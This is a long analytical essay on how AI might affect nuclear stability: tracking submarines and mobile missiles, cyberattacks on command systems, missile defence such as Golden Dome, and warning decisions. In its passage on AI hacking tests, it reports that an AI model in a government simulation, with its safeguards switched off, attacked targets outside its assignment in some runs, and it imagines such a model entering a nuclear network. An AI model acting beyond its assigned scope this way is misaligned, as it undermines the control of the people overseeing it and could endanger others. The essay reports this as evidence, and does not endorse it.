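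A state that is far behind could rarely hope to disarm the leader, so it is more likely to try to protect its own weapons. It might scatter them, allow lower-ranking commanders to launch them, or plan to launch on warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* expects the states with least confidence in their second-strike capability to be most tempted by risky uses of AI, and suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the further step of automating retaliation so that it could still happen after a first strike had crippled the command system. These measures make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but an accidental or mistaken launch more likely. A government could take all of them out of fear of an attack that would have failed anyway, much as the Soviet Union mistakenly feared a Pershing II strike on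 Moscow.

Real vulnerability that a state doesn't know about creates a different danger. If one state secretly learned to track its rival's submarines, the rival would not be afraid or take precautions, but the first state might be tempted to strike in a crisis. Press treats this temptation and the fear of being struck as separate reasons to worry about vulnerable forces. People may also overrate a new technology before they have much experience with it. An attacker could then wrongly believe that a disarming strike would work, and its rival could believe it too.

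A frightened government may be hard to reassure. Some scholars argue that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, and on that view the 60 per cent odds in the submarine example should reassure the defender. Press observes that almost all nuclear-armed states have rejected this reasoning for their own forces and want retaliation to be assured. China was long the exception, but it has begun to build a force that meets this standard.

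### Where the two sides part

The disagreement covers four main points:

- Hidden forces. Pimpale expects an attacker to follow submarines and mobile launchers continuously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that a launcher may have moved by the time a weapon arrives, so the attacker would have to keep track of every one until impact.
- Command systems and defences. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more weapons, and interceptors might stop the rest. The doubters expect backup systems to keep working and decoys to remain cheaper than interceptors.
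- Warning and decisions. AI might detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. It might also lead officers to trust a false alarm, or persuade leaders that they have to decide faster.
- Fear of a rival's lead. Pimpale argues that a lagging state would have to act before the gap became too large, perhaps by sabotaging its rival's AI, because the leader would have little reason to sign a treaty that limited its own advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that a state that can still retaliate will keep much of its bargaining power even if it falls far behind. A government that agreed with them would have less reason to take the risk.

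## Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker has to detect it, distinguish it from harmless objects and still know where it is when the warhead arrives. AI can help with each step by extracting more information from sensor data, but it cannot recover what no sensor recorded or make a missile arrive sooner. These limits affect the search for mobile missiles very differently from the search for submarines.

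### Watching the roads

Camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions occur together over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Using a year of hourly weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases, they found that cameras could have seen all four at once in less than 1 per cent of the hours. More satellites and better image analysis would not increase these percentages.

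Radar works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite can build a detailed picture of the ground as it moves along its orbit. It can also detect moving vehicles, because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. But this is difficult from space, because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more.

Constant radar coverage used to be too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 large radar satellites that would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The fleet could have produced detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, and reaching 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites. Commercial firms now build small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

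Each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one. By that measure, matching the fleet of 21 would take about 2,100 small satellites, costing roughly $10–21 billion before launch, and matching the fleet of 88 would take about 8,800. The comparison is rough because many small satellites also pass over the same place more often than a few large ones.

Launcher crews may also reveal themselves by radio. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, point out that a mobile intercontinental missile usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, and that the people in this convoy need to talk to one another. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target the new Soviet mobile missiles. According to a declassified official history, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of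 them. Satellites alone could probably locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but over time analysts could combine intercepted messages with photographs of roads and terrain to learn where launchers usually went. Nobody outside the government knows how well this worked, because censors blacked out the two pages of the history that describe it.

### What AI adds to the search

By 2018 the Pentagon was funding research into AI that could search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea was preparing to launch a missile. Software can examine far more images than analysts, but launchers are so rare among ordinary vehicles that even an accurate program would raise many false alarms.

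Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers on its roads among 100,000 heavy lorries. A program that correctly flags 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lorries would pick out 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries. If a second sensor were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, keeping only the vehicles that both flagged would leave about 98 launchers and 10 lorries. But a good decoy might fool both sensors, and then the second would add little.

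AI could also predict where launchers will go, which would help track them when satellites lose sight of them. The Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons with its vehicle, so it could use only certain roads, and software could learn from years of observation which ones its crews preferred. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation argues that scholars have played down regular gaps of tens of minutes in satellite coverage, which would repeatedly give launchers a chance to move. If software had a 95 per cent chance of picking out the right truck after each gap, it would have about a 36 per cent chance of still following that truck after 20 gaps. With a 99 per cent chance at each gap, the overall chance would be about 82 per cent.

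A program's estimate of its own accuracy can be badly wrong. In a US Air Force experiment, a program was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then tested on data showing several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. The result dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved greatly since, so the figures are a poor guide to present accuracy. But any program trained on launchers in peacetime could have a similar problem in war, when crews might use new disguises and routes.

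### The minutes between sighting and impact

Even a perfect sighting of a mobile launcher goes out of date while the attacker's missile is in flight. In an invented example, a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The attacker does not know which way the launcher went, so the attack has to cover everywhere it could have reached.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Distance the launcher could drive | Warheads needed if it stays on one road | Warheads needed if it can go in any direction |
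|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 7 km | 3 | 6 |
| 31 minutes | 21 km | 7 | 48 |
| 40 minutes | 27 km | 9 | 79 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 14 | 178 |

The figures for open country are minimums, because the circles of destruction would have to overlap to leave no gaps. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads against a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen against one that can use several roads or leave them.

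If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, AI that cut the delay before launch from ten minutes to one would reduce the number of warheads needed per launcher in open country from 79 to 48. Attacking 100 launchers this way would still take 4,800 warheads, far more than the United States has deployed. The delay also includes the time needed to give missiles new targets. In 1988 an Air Force analysis found that improved procedures could cut this time to just under 12 minutes for ten Minuteman missiles, and the United States has since upgraded both its land-based and its submarine missiles so that they can be retargeted faster.

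A shorter flight would reduce the number of warheads needed more than faster analysis would. In the table, an attacker whose missiles arrive ten minutes after launch needs only 6 warheads, even in open country, but has to get close enough to fire them. The attacker could instead send new coordinates to a missile in flight. The United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Current ballistic warheads also cannot change course once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch.

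### The North Korean study and the Scud hunt

Lieber and Press tested their argument about mobile missiles by mapping how much of North Korea's road network could be covered by satellites and other remote sensors. They concluded that North Korean launchers were very exposed to detection. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, calls the analysis impressive but thinks it may give an exaggerated picture, because a footnote concedes that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times. Covering a road also gives an attacker only a chance to see a launcher, which the attacker must still recognise and hit before it moves.

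Long and Green consider the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War a poor guide to a nuclear attack. Sceptics often cite it because American-led forces flew about 1,500 sorties without confirming the destruction of a single launcher. But American analysts had not studied the Scud force beforehand, and the Iraqis sent orders by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. Pilots used conventional weapons, which need a more exact location than nuclear ones, and they took few risks because Scuds could not reach the United States. An intercontinental missile on its launcher is also harder to hide, because it weighs more than twice as much as a Scud.

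These are good reasons not to rely on the Scud hunt, but they do not show that a hunt for nuclear missiles would succeed. An attacker could use more powerful weapons and prepare for years, but a few missed launchers would matter much more than they did in 1991.

### Listening for submarines

Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening. Long and Green describe how well this worked for the United States during much of the Cold War. At a certain depth, temperature and pressure trap sound in a layer of water, where it can travel hundreds of miles and remain clear. The United States placed microphones on the seabed to pick up this sound. The microphones gave a Soviet submarine's rough position, and aircraft and quiet attack submarines then went to find it.

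Early Soviet missile submarines had to get close to the United States to be within range. Those in the Atlantic passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way, so the US Navy knew where to wait for them. Sometimes an American submarine followed a Soviet one for its whole patrol. American and Soviet submarines collided at least three times in 1970 alone.

In the 1970s, longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay near home, where their own navy could protect them. Sound also travelled less far in these shallow waters than in deeper water. The United States responded with ships that towed long lines of microphones, with listening devices that it could lay at short notice, and reportedly with taps on Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled being confident that he could do "something quite serious" to Soviet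 missile submarines very quickly.

The tracking of the early submarines is strong evidence that a hidden force can be easier to find than outside experts believe. The evidence for the 1980s is weaker because it relies heavily on the recollections of American officers and on records that are still partly secret. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked.

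### Could the oceans become transparent?

AI could help listeners separate a submarine's sound from the noise of waves, ships and marine life. In open water, where sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. If software let a microphone pick up sounds a quarter as strong as before, its range would double and it would cover four times the area. If engineers then cut the submarine's noise to a quarter, the range would return to its original length. If the submarine's sound is too faint, the recording doesn't contain enough information for any software to distinguish it from the background.

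The software also needs recordings to learn from, and a navy that rarely finds its rival's quietest submarines will have few recordings of them. The navy could train the software on recordings of its own submarines, but those submarines may sound different.

AI might predict a submarine's course after a navy has lost contact. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 110 kilometres of its last known position after 12 hours, an area almost as large as Switzerland. Records of earlier patrols could help AI predict which parts to search first, unless the captain had changed his habits.

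Some strategists think that new sensors will make the oceans "transparent". One proposal is to use radar satellites to detect the waves a submarine makes at the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast submarine close to the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the satellite scans a large area, its images are about ten times less detailed. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, so AI could not find it by analysing these images.

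Press expects more from underwater drones and from quantum sensors, which use atoms and other very small systems to measure faint physical effects. He wrote in 2023 that even sceptics expected fairly mature quantum sensors in about a decade. But a mature sensor might still have too short a range to search an ocean. Drones can get closer to a submarine, but a drone following one underwater could not easily report the submarine's position without surfacing or making a noise that could reveal the drone.

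Lieber and Press had to use Cold War data to assess submarines because navies keep current capabilities secret. Ludvik therefore thinks their article shows how vulnerable submarines once were and could become, but not how vulnerable they are now. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that could reliably locate submerged submarines and mobile launchers would be especially destabilising. He gives no example of a state that has achieved this.

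### What the hiders can do

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the search for them as evolving in response to each other. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Satellite photographs could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Roadside sensors might have done better, because some can identify a vehicle, and occasionally its cargo, from vibration, sound or radiation, but someone would first have had to place them there.

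Hiders can also attack the software. Altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program misidentify what it shows. A picture altered to fool one program often fools others too, so a state could practise on its own software without access to its rival's. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such alterations. However, most of this work used digital pictures. A disguise for a launcher would have to work in changing light, from many angles, and against radar as well as cameras.

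Generative AI could produce convincing false radio traffic. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Software could also plan journeys around satellite passes, which are easy to predict, but this would become less useful as more satellites closed the gaps between passes.

Early in a war, when the attacker first meets disguises the defender has kept in reserve, AI probably helps the defender hide its forces at least as much as it helps the attacker find them. In a long peacetime competition, however, the attacker can update its software overnight, while the defender may need years to build quieter submarines or new vehicles. The defender may also never learn that an old disguise has stopped working.

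Other protective measures have drawbacks. Tunnels hide launchers from satellites, but an attacker that finds the entrances can try to block them. Landlines and couriers leave few signals to intercept, but they slow orders and tie launchers to places that messengers can reach.

A threatened state might attack the radar satellites. This would have worked well against a fleet of 21 expensive satellites, but a large fleet of small ones is much harder to disable because its owner can replace losses quickly. A single rocket already carries about 60 communication satellites into orbit. Jamming the satellites' radar might be easier than disabling them, although it would also show that the jammer had something to hide.

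Even without continuous tracking, satellites could make a crisis more dangerous. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who could see launchers and submarines preparing to leave their bases might think it had to strike before they dispersed. This weakens Kent's case for early alerts, because an attacker with good surveillance might be most tempted to strike in the hours before the weapons are out of reach.

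### Why some states are more exposed than others

North Korea is among the most exposed countries because it is small and has few roads and weak air defences. Stealth drones could watch its launchers from overhead as well as from beyond its borders. Long and Green note that American stealth drones of this kind had flown undetected over Pakistan and Iran before one crashed in Iran in 2011. North Korea has tried to make its missiles harder to target. According to RANE's *North Korea Cultivates Ultimate Deterrence* (2017), its Pukkuksong-2 missile travels on a tracked vehicle, which can leave the road more easily, and uses solid fuel, which shortens launch preparation. North Korea has also fired a missile from a train, as Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* describes.

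China has far more space and money, but for decades it accepted a much less secure force than the United States or Russia did. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled how China's weapons would have fared against a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. Wu, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, calls the principle behind this policy "first strike uncertainty" in *Certainty of Uncertainty*. It was enough that an attacker could not be confident of destroying all of China's weapons, even if China could not be sure that they would survive.

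In the abstract of a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wu judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical strength. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), he also rates the risk of a conventional war between the two countries accidentally turning nuclear as extremely low, provided both sides show restraint. That assessment takes into account Chinese fears of losing weapons before China could use them.

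Wu's work helps correct the idea that any loss of concealment is disastrous, since deterrence held while China's forces were quite vulnerable. But the two countries had no crisis in those years as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, so the policy never faced a severe test. China's new silos suggest that its leaders no longer accept so much uncertainty.

Russia can move its launchers around an enormous territory with strong air defences and keep its submarines in waters close to home. The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, but its submarines can reach deep ocean without passing through straits near a rival's coast. Chinese submarines heading for the open Pacific have to pass between islands, many of which belong to American allies or partners, and these passages are a good place to listen for them.

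Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and usually has only one on patrol, so a rival would have to find just one boat. Ludvik expects the great powers to be able to keep their forces safe if they are willing to pay, but he expects this to be harder for states with medium-sized arsenals, such as Britain and France. Small nuclear states may be unable to keep up. He notes that doubts about the survival of small states' weapons are not new, and that no past crisis between a small nuclear state and a stronger rival ended in a disarming strike, partly because of fear of a conventional war and the involvement of allies.

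### Signs that concealment is failing

During the Cold War, the United States followed noisy submarines through narrow seas. Commercial satellites now photograph chosen sites several times a day. But no public evidence shows that any state can continuously track a large country's mobile launchers or find quiet submarines across an open ocean, with or without AI. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* judged that detection technology did not yet threaten American or Russian mobile forces. That assessment predates the most recent advances in AI, so it should carry limited weight now.

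Better evidence would come from trials in which researchers used satellite images to locate launchers outside their bases, then checked the results against the launchers' true positions. The trials would need to include decoys new to the software and report how often researchers lost track of a launcher. A state preparing to use such information in a first strike would probably also buy missiles that could accept new coordinates in flight and enough radar satellites to reduce gaps in coverage to a few minutes, and either purchase would be hard to keep secret for long.

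There would be fewer outward signs that a navy had learned to track its rival's submarines, because it would try to hide the fact. The first sign might be a change in the rival's behaviour. Soviet leaders learned about American tracking methods from a spy ring inside the US Navy, and their naval deployments in the 1980s suggest that they took the threat seriously. If a navy today suddenly pulled its missile submarines back into defended waters, or gave them many more escorts, it might have learned that a rival could track them.

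Governments can also test their concealment by having their best searchers look for their own submarines and launchers. If the searchers found more of them each year despite new decoys and quieter engines, that would be a serious warning, although the public would probably not hear of it.

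## Could AI help disable command systems or stop the retaliation?

Even a submarine that no enemy can find deters only if its crew can receive an order to fire and its warheads can reach their targets. Wohlstetter listed both requirements among his six hurdles. An attacker that could not destroy every hidden weapon might use AI to help disable the command system or intercept whatever the surviving forces launched.

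### What a command system has to do after an attack

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two rules for American nuclear weapons. They must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never work without that order. Guaranteeing that they will work is hardest after a first strike, because somebody with authority has to be alive, learn which forces have survived, choose a response and send an order that crews can recognise as genuine.

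The United States protects this process mainly by having several ways of doing each job. Its main command centre is in the Pentagon, and an alternate is inside a mountain in Pennsylvania. An enemy knows where both are, so the president can also give orders from a converted Boeing 747. The same order goes out by radio, satellite and aircraft at the same time. One of these aircraft, the E-6B, trails a long antenna whose very-low-frequency radio signals pass through seawater, so submarines can receive an order without surfacing. Its crew can also launch land-based missiles if the command posts on the ground stop working.

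Governments can also delegate authority in advance. If the American ground centres fail, a senior officer on an airborne command post may direct nuclear operations under secret procedures. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Delegation makes an unauthorised launch more likely. The electronic locks on most American warheads reduce that risk by preventing a rogue crew from arming a weapon without a code, but they also stop a loyal crew if the code doesn't arrive.

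Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of blocking each of five communication routes. If the routes fail independently, it blocks all five about 33 per cent of the time. If all five depend on the same software, a single flaw could raise that to 80 per cent. Many core parts of the American system are old and partly analogue, which limits their exposure to modern hacking. Hays warns that connecting them to new digital equipment gives intruders more ways in. Replacing five different old systems with five copies of one new system could therefore make the network easier to block, even if the new system were better than any of the old ones.

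An attacker might only need to delay the order to retaliate. If the order arrives half an hour late, missiles in silos may already be destroyed, but a submarine that receives it two days late can still fire. Blocking communications therefore helps most against weapons that are already vulnerable. To prevent retaliation from submarines, the attacker would have to keep them cut off until it found them or the war ended, and even then they could retaliate under letters of last resort.

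### What tests of AI hacking show

In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. Under the 2025 version of those rules, a model reached this level if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new attacks on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

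The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. These figures reflect both how often each model strayed from its task and how skilled it was, so they do not measure ability alone.

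These results fall far short of showing that AI could disable a nuclear command system. A test network has to be reachable, whereas parts of a military command system may have no outside connection. Those parts may also run on equipment whose design is secret, so a model would have had little to learn from. Even if a model broke into a real company's network, that would not show it could get into such a system. The attacker also needs access that stays hidden for months or years, then works on nearly every communication route at once, at a chosen hour, without a full rehearsal.

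Isolated systems can still be attacked, however. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But the damage was gradual and limited to that plant, and Iran recovered from it.

The boundary of a nuclear command system is also hard to draw. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, and that many non-nuclear networks and sensors feed them information. An intruder might corrupt the information that reaches a leader without touching the channel that carries the launch order.

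An adversary could also target the people who run nuclear forces. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. Some worried that AI could use the data people leave behind on phones and online to identify staff with nuclear duties, and then help an adversary deceive, harass or blackmail them. Disconnecting computers from networks would not prevent this. The interviews show what specialists think is possible, and Shaw and colleagues do not claim that anyone has done this to a nuclear force.

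AI can also help the defender. A network's owner can search it for flaws with full access to the code and equipment, while an intruder has to work from outside and avoid notice. Hays adds that AI could detect jamming or an intrusion and reroute messages faster than people could, and the Pentagon's research agency is developing software to defend networks in this way. But he warns that automatic rerouting might accidentally leave out someone who should take part in the decision. Nuclear equipment also has to pass rigorous certification, so a flaw that AI finds in an afternoon may take far longer to repair. For the next few years, the defender's advantage will probably depend more on how fast it can make repairs than on how good its AI is.

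### When spying looks like preparation for a first strike

Acton argues in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that an attack on a command system could start a nuclear war even if the attacker never intended one. "Entanglement" means that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same satellites, radars and communications. In a conventional war, each side has ordinary military reasons to disable these systems. If one side does so, the other loses part of its nuclear warning or communications and cannot be sure that this was only a side effect. Hays gives the American example of a group of communications satellites certified to carry nuclear orders but used mostly for conventional messages.

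Spying raises a similar problem because software planted to copy messages may look much like software meant to block them, and the same access can serve both purposes. Even if the victim correctly judges that the intruder has only copied messages so far, the intruder could start blocking them later.

How alarming a discovery is depends on what the victim already believed. In an invented example, a rival planning a first strike has a 90 per cent chance of breaking into the command system to spy and a 90 per cent chance of disabling part of it. A rival with no such plan has a 30 per cent chance of spying and a 5 per cent chance of disabling part of the system for conventional reasons. The table shows how the victim should revise its estimate of the chance that a first strike is coming.

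| Estimate before the discovery | After finding a spy in the system | After finding part of it disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (quiet period) | 6% | 27% |
| 20% (serious crisis) | 43% | 82% |

In Schelling's main example, a government attacks once it puts the risk of being attacked above 50 per cent. By that standard, it could tolerate finding a spy even in a crisis, but not losing part of its command system. If every state spied on every other all the time, finding a spy would be no evidence of a coming attack, and some governments may already see it that way.

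AI lets a state attempt many more intrusions, so its rival will probably discover more of them. A model might also stray from its assignment, as Astra did in the British simulation, and enter a nuclear network that nobody had told it to enter. The government responsible would then have to convince a frightened rival that the intrusion was a mistake.

There is little evidence from real wars. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond as though a nuclear attack were beginning. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear attack. The same drone attack by the United States would have been far more alarming.

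Governments could reduce the danger by giving nuclear forces their own satellites, so that a rival fighting a conventional war would know which ones to avoid. But separate systems cost more, and a rival planning a disarming strike would also know exactly which satellites to attack. Hays treats the choice as unsettled.

### Why a weak shield can still look useful

No missile defence now in prospect could stop a full Russian attack. But a government that planned to strike first might consider its defence adequate, because the defence would face only the weapons that survived the strike.

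Suppose a state has 200 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, and its rival has 1,000 warheads. The state fires one interceptor at each warhead it can, and more than one if it has interceptors to spare.

| What the rival launches | Warheads | Interceptors available | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its whole force | 1,000 | 1 each for 200 of them | 860 |
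| What is left after losing 90% | 100 | 2 each | 9 |
| What is left after losing 95% | 50 | 4 each | fewer than 1 |

The shield stops 14 per cent of the full attack but 91 per cent of the smaller one that would follow a first strike. Without the shield, striking first would reduce the number of arriving warheads from 1,000 to 100, and either number would ruin the country. With the shield, the number would fall from 860 to 9. Nine would still be the worst catastrophe in the state's history, but a leader who thought war was unavoidable might prefer it to 860. The rival can do the same calculation, so it has reason to fear the shield even if the state built it only as a precaution.

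These figures assume that the state can tell warheads from decoys. If 900 convincing decoys accompanied the 100 surviving warheads, the interceptors would stop only about 14 warheads and 86 would arrive. AI could make a large difference by telling them apart, and Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using it to pick out missiles in cluttered conditions. Software that sorted the objects perfectly would bring the number of arriving warheads back down to nine. No software could do this if the decoys looked the same as warheads to every sensor.

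The rival could also adjust its forces so that 100 warheads would arrive again, for which it would need 240 to survive the first strike. It could enlarge its arsenal to 2,400 warheads or raise the share that survives from 10 to 24 per cent by hiding and protecting them better. Raising the survival rate does more for crisis stability, but adding warheads may be quicker.

Such worries helped persuade the United States to leave itself open to Russian and Chinese retaliation, according to a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2025). Kent and Thaler found in 1990 that competing nationwide defences would generally erode first-strike stability. They allowed one possible exception, for a defence strong enough to stop an accidental launch, an unauthorised one or an attack by a third country, but too weak to matter between the superpowers. In the example above, 20 interceptors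 would fit this description. With four fired at each of five missiles, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping all five, but 86 of the 100 surviving warheads would still get through.

Kent and Thaler thought that even the first stage of the American defences then planned would probably exceed the safe level. They also thought effective bombers on both sides were critical to any attempt to shift from retaliation to defence. This is probably because a missile shield cannot stop aircraft, so each side could still retaliate during the shift.

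### Golden Dome

The United States now relies on 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a far more ambitious defence against missile attack by enemies of every size. That May, he said the system, called Golden Dome, would protect the country "close to 100%", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*.

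The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower aim in September 2026. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the priority is to stop an attack by a "rogue" state, or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A stage due by 2028 will mainly connect existing defences, and one due by 2035 will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. In November the programme's deputy director said that its command-and-control system had passed several tests, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Pentagon has released few details of the tests.

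Cost estimates differ widely. Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten years, or about $18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years, or about $60 billion a year, for a system that would do everything Trump ordered. Guetlein's narrower aim probably explains part of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much because the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office. Funding for 2027 is also in doubt. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special one-off bill and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Senators on the committee that funds defence objected and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead.

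Orbital interceptors would do the most to turn Golden Dome into a defence against Russia and China, but they are its least advanced part. By August 2026 twelve companies had passed ground tests. Flight tests are to begin in 2027, and ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* puts the final test, in which a prototype must destroy a missile in flight, in 2029. The government could start buying the interceptors in 2030.

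Officials make large but vague claims for AI in missile defence. Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, quotes Guetlein promising a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated". Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, named AI among the innovations that would make it "impenetrable". Neither said how many more warheads AI would stop. Hays describes a more specific use, in which AI would combine data from many radars and satellites and assign sensors to track each missile. This could give interceptors earlier and better information, but it would not increase the number of interceptors.

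### How Russia and China have responded

Russia and China condemned Golden Dome as deeply destabilising in their joint statement of May 2025. They objected that it rejected the link between offensive and defensive weapons, the basis of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Russia and China were already working on weapons that could get around such a defence. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a manoeuvring glide vehicle as answers to American missile defences. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that travelled partly in orbit. Hays points out that such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, where the country has dismantled some of its warning radars. He also says Russia may be preparing to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit, which could threaten large numbers of satellites.

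These programmes began before Golden Dome, so they are not evidence of a reaction to it. They suggest that both governments take American defences seriously long before those defences could stop a large attack. The governments may also have other motives. China, for instance, might want a larger and more varied arsenal whatever the United States built.

### The case for defences

In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues that the old reasoning no longer applies because it assumed two rivals of similar strength, whereas Russia and China together could achieve superiority in a first strike on the United States. He also thinks that if the United States is largely undefended, an enemy might be tempted to make a carefully limited attack, hoping that fear of a larger one would stop Washington from responding.

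Peters's point about limited attacks is partly persuasive, since even a small missile defense could disrupt an attack with a few missiles. His point about two enemies is a better argument for protecting American weapons than for protecting American cities. If Russia and China could together destroy more of the US force, the remedy that would alarm them least is to make more of that force able to survive an attack.

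Missile defences can help with that too. In the mid-1970s the United States briefly operated a system in North Dakota, called Safeguard, to protect missile silos. If an attacker needs two warheads for each silo and the defender can stop half of those that arrive, the attacker must send about four per silo, but the defender's cities are as exposed as before. Such a defence makes a first strike less rewarding without making its owner any safer from retaliation. The same is true of protecting leaders against surprise attack, one of Golden Dome's stated priorities, because leaders who expect to survive have less need to decide within minutes.

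But a rival has to be able to see the difference. Short-range interceptors beside a silo field can protect little besides the silos. Interceptors in orbit pass over much of the world, and the ones that could protect Washington from a surprise attack could also stop missiles that Russia or China launched in retaliation. In late 2025, the Pentagon declined to tell journalists how many interceptors Golden Dome would have. Russian and Chinese planners therefore have to guess, and they are likely to prepare for a high number.

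## Would AI make warning and launch decisions safer or more hasty?

A government that expects an enemy's missile shield to stop most of the weapons that survive a first strike has a reason to launch before it loses any. It then depends heavily on its warning system and the people who interpret the warnings. AI could help detect an attack, advise leaders on how to respond, or launch weapons without a further human decision.

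### What an alarm means in a quiet week and in a crisis

In an invented example, a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without an attack, or about once every three years. If the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, the system would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real alarm in a million days. If the daily chance is one in a thousand, it would give about 999 false alarms and 990 real ones over the same period. The last column of the table shows what would change if AI made false alarms 100 times rarer.

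| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real | The same, with false alarms 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (quiet period) | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (serious crisis) | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 (extreme crisis) | 91% | 99.9% |

The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 were not in an acute crisis, so any alarm they saw was probably false. In a serious crisis, an identical alarm from the same equipment could be as likely to be true as false. With Schelling's usual payoffs, striking would then be as good as waiting.

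A day without an alarm also lowers the estimated chance of an attack. With this system, an estimate of one in a thousand would fall to about one in 100,000. AI that missed fewer attacks would lower it further, and that reassurance would help a frightened government to wait.

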